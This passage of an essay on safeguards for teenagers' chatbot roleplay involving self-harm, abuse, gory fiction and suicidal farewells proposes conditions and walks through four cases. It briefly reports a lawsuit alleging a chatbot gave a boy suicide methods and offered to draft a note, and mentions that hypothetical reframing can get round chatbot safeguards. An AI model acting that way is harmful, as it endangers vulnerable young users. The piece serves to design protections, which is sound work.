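To move towards an ending, the scene would need something new to happen before the insults become repetitive. After two or three cruel replies, the narrator could have a boy at the next table look up, or ask what Mara does now. The friends don't have to turn nice, since that would annoy many players and might be false comfort. It would be more useful for Mara to do something the girl could do too.

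To check on the girl, the chatbot might break character and write, "I'm stepping out of the story for a second. Is this about Mara, or is some of it about you?" If she says it's only a story, the scene can usually continue. The chatbot should save this question for signs that the story and her life have begun to merge, such as a real name or a plan for tomorrow, because she would soon learn to dismiss it if it came after every sad line.

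To affect most scenes, time limits need to be much shorter than the intervals between legally required reminders. Nobody knows the right limit for a teenager's story, but the 10 to 15 minutes that AVATAR therapy allows is a possible starting point. A company could suggest stopping at a pause in the plot around then, instead of cutting the girl off while her friends are laughing at her. OpenAI already lets parents set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. Quiet hours would prevent a cry with an angst bot at 2 a.m., but they could also leave a teenager in crisis without a reply, so a crisis contact should remain available.

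Leaving out method detail is the easiest condition to defend, because a story loses nothing important without it. OpenAI (2025), in an earlier version of its Model Spec, already treated self-harm instructions as harmful for users of any age. Researchers have found that reframing a question as hypothetical can get round a chatbot's safeguards, so the condition should cover the whole story, including details the user requests one at a time.

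A character rewards self-harm if, in the story, self-harm gets the user something they want. For example, a cold boyfriend might become loving only when the user's character hurts herself, or a dead friend might promise that they will be together again if she dies. The condition still lets a character hurt herself, but the chatbot shouldn't write self-harm as what finally makes people care. This matters most when the user is attached to the character, as Sewell Setzer's mother alleged he was. Nobody has tested the condition, but it has so little downside that waiting for a trial would make no sense.

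Orygen's advice on communicating safely online about self-harm and suicide is that under-18s should not keep such communications secret, even if someone asks them to, and should tell one or more trusted adults. A chatbot could ask the girl whom she could tell and help her write the first message. An automatic alert to a parent is less reliable, and a parent is sometimes the wrong person to tell. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

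These conditions can conflict. The chatbot might break character just as the story turns hopeful, or a time limit might end the scene before then. If a company had to start with only some of the conditions, the first priorities would be to leave out method details, avoid rewarding self-harm and offer a way to reach a person. Mistakes in these areas can be fatal, and most stories don't need the material that these conditions remove.

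### Four cases

| Case | Refuse | Take part freely | Take part on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 16-year-old is writing a short story about self-harm | Declines the subject | Writes whatever she asks for | Helps with the people and the aftermath, but not methods |
| A 14-year-old casts the chatbot as a real abuser | Declines and moves on | Plays him and invents new threats | Declines the part but keeps talking |
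| A 13-year-old wants comic gore | Declines | Plays along at any level of detail | Plays along and keeps it silly |
| A farewell in a story sounds real | Ends the chat with a crisis number | Writes the next scene | Stops the story and asks |

Suppose the 16-year-old's story is about a boy called Sam whose sister works out why he won't come swimming. A flat refusal would fail the girl as a writer and might suggest that the subject is too shameful to mention. The chatbot can help with what the sister notices, what she is afraid to ask and how Sam reacts. It doesn't need to describe what Sam uses to hurt himself or give tips for hiding the injuries. It could also ask the girl once, without making a fuss, whether the story is close to anything in her own life.

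An opinion piece on ArcaMax argues that creative writing should not be a reason for ChatGPT to discuss suicide. It cites a lawsuit in which a couple allege that ChatGPT told their son about methods of ending his life and offered to help write a suicide note. This is a strong objection to unrestricted help with fiction, but a chatbot can meet most of it by leaving out anything useful outside the story. That includes a full suicide note, because a character's note could also serve as a real one. The story can instead say that the character's sister found the note and couldn't read past the first line.

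If a 14-year-old gives the chatbot his stepfather's name and describes what the stepfather calls him, the chatbot should refuse to play the stepfather. In AVATAR therapy, a therapist controls what the hostile figure says. A chatbot would make up new threats, which the boy might later half-remember as real.

But if the chatbot only refuses, it ignores a boy who may be telling someone for the first time. It should say that it won't play his stepfather, ask whether he is safe now, and help him find a child-protection helpline or an adult outside the home, such as a teacher. An automatic alert to his parents could reach the stepfather and put the boy in more danger. Later, if he wants a story, the chatbot could help him write one in which somebody comes to the door and believes him. This borrows an idea from rescripting but doesn't replace treatment.

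The conversation won't always show that an abuser is real. A cruel stepfather is a stock character in fiction, and the boy may give no sign that he has one. When someone creates a character like this, the service could at least ask whether it is based on a person they know.

The 13-year-old wants to roleplay driving a lawn mower through an army of zombies, similar to Quentin's "funny violence". A chatbot following OpenAI's current rule would refuse because he is playing the driver, yet there is little evidence that such a scene would harm him. Regular gamers felt barely more aggressive after playing, whether or not the game was violent. Refusing would spoil his fun and might lead him to a service that combines violence with sexual content.

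So the chatbot should play along, keeping the violence to what he could find in a cartoon or game for his age. Content grades like Latitude's seem more sensible here than a blanket ban. If he names the zombies after boys in his class and replaces the mower with a weapon he could actually get, the scene is no longer comic and the chatbot should ask him about it.

The farewell is the hardest to recognise. A 15-year-old girl has spent a month playing a page in a castle. Tonight the page writes to everyone she loves, gives her dog to the cook and says she won't be at breakfast. The dog has the same name as the girl's own dog, and earlier in the evening the girl mentioned that she had stopped going to school.

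When an adolescent's roleplay suggests that she may be suicidal, the chatbot should stop the story and ask her directly, out of character, whether she is thinking about killing herself. Reciting a crisis number and closing the chat would leave her alone, and if the chatbot continues the story, its reply may be the last thing she reads. A review of 13 studies by Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about them.

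This is also the one case in which the chatbot shouldn't continue at once if she says "it's just a story." It could say that Biscuit's name was cause for concern, then ask whether she is safe tonight and who else is at home. If she says she might act on the thoughts, it should urge her to contact emergency services or a crisis line and to wake someone in the house, and it should keep replying while she does. If she was only writing a sad chapter, she can resume the castle story tomorrow.
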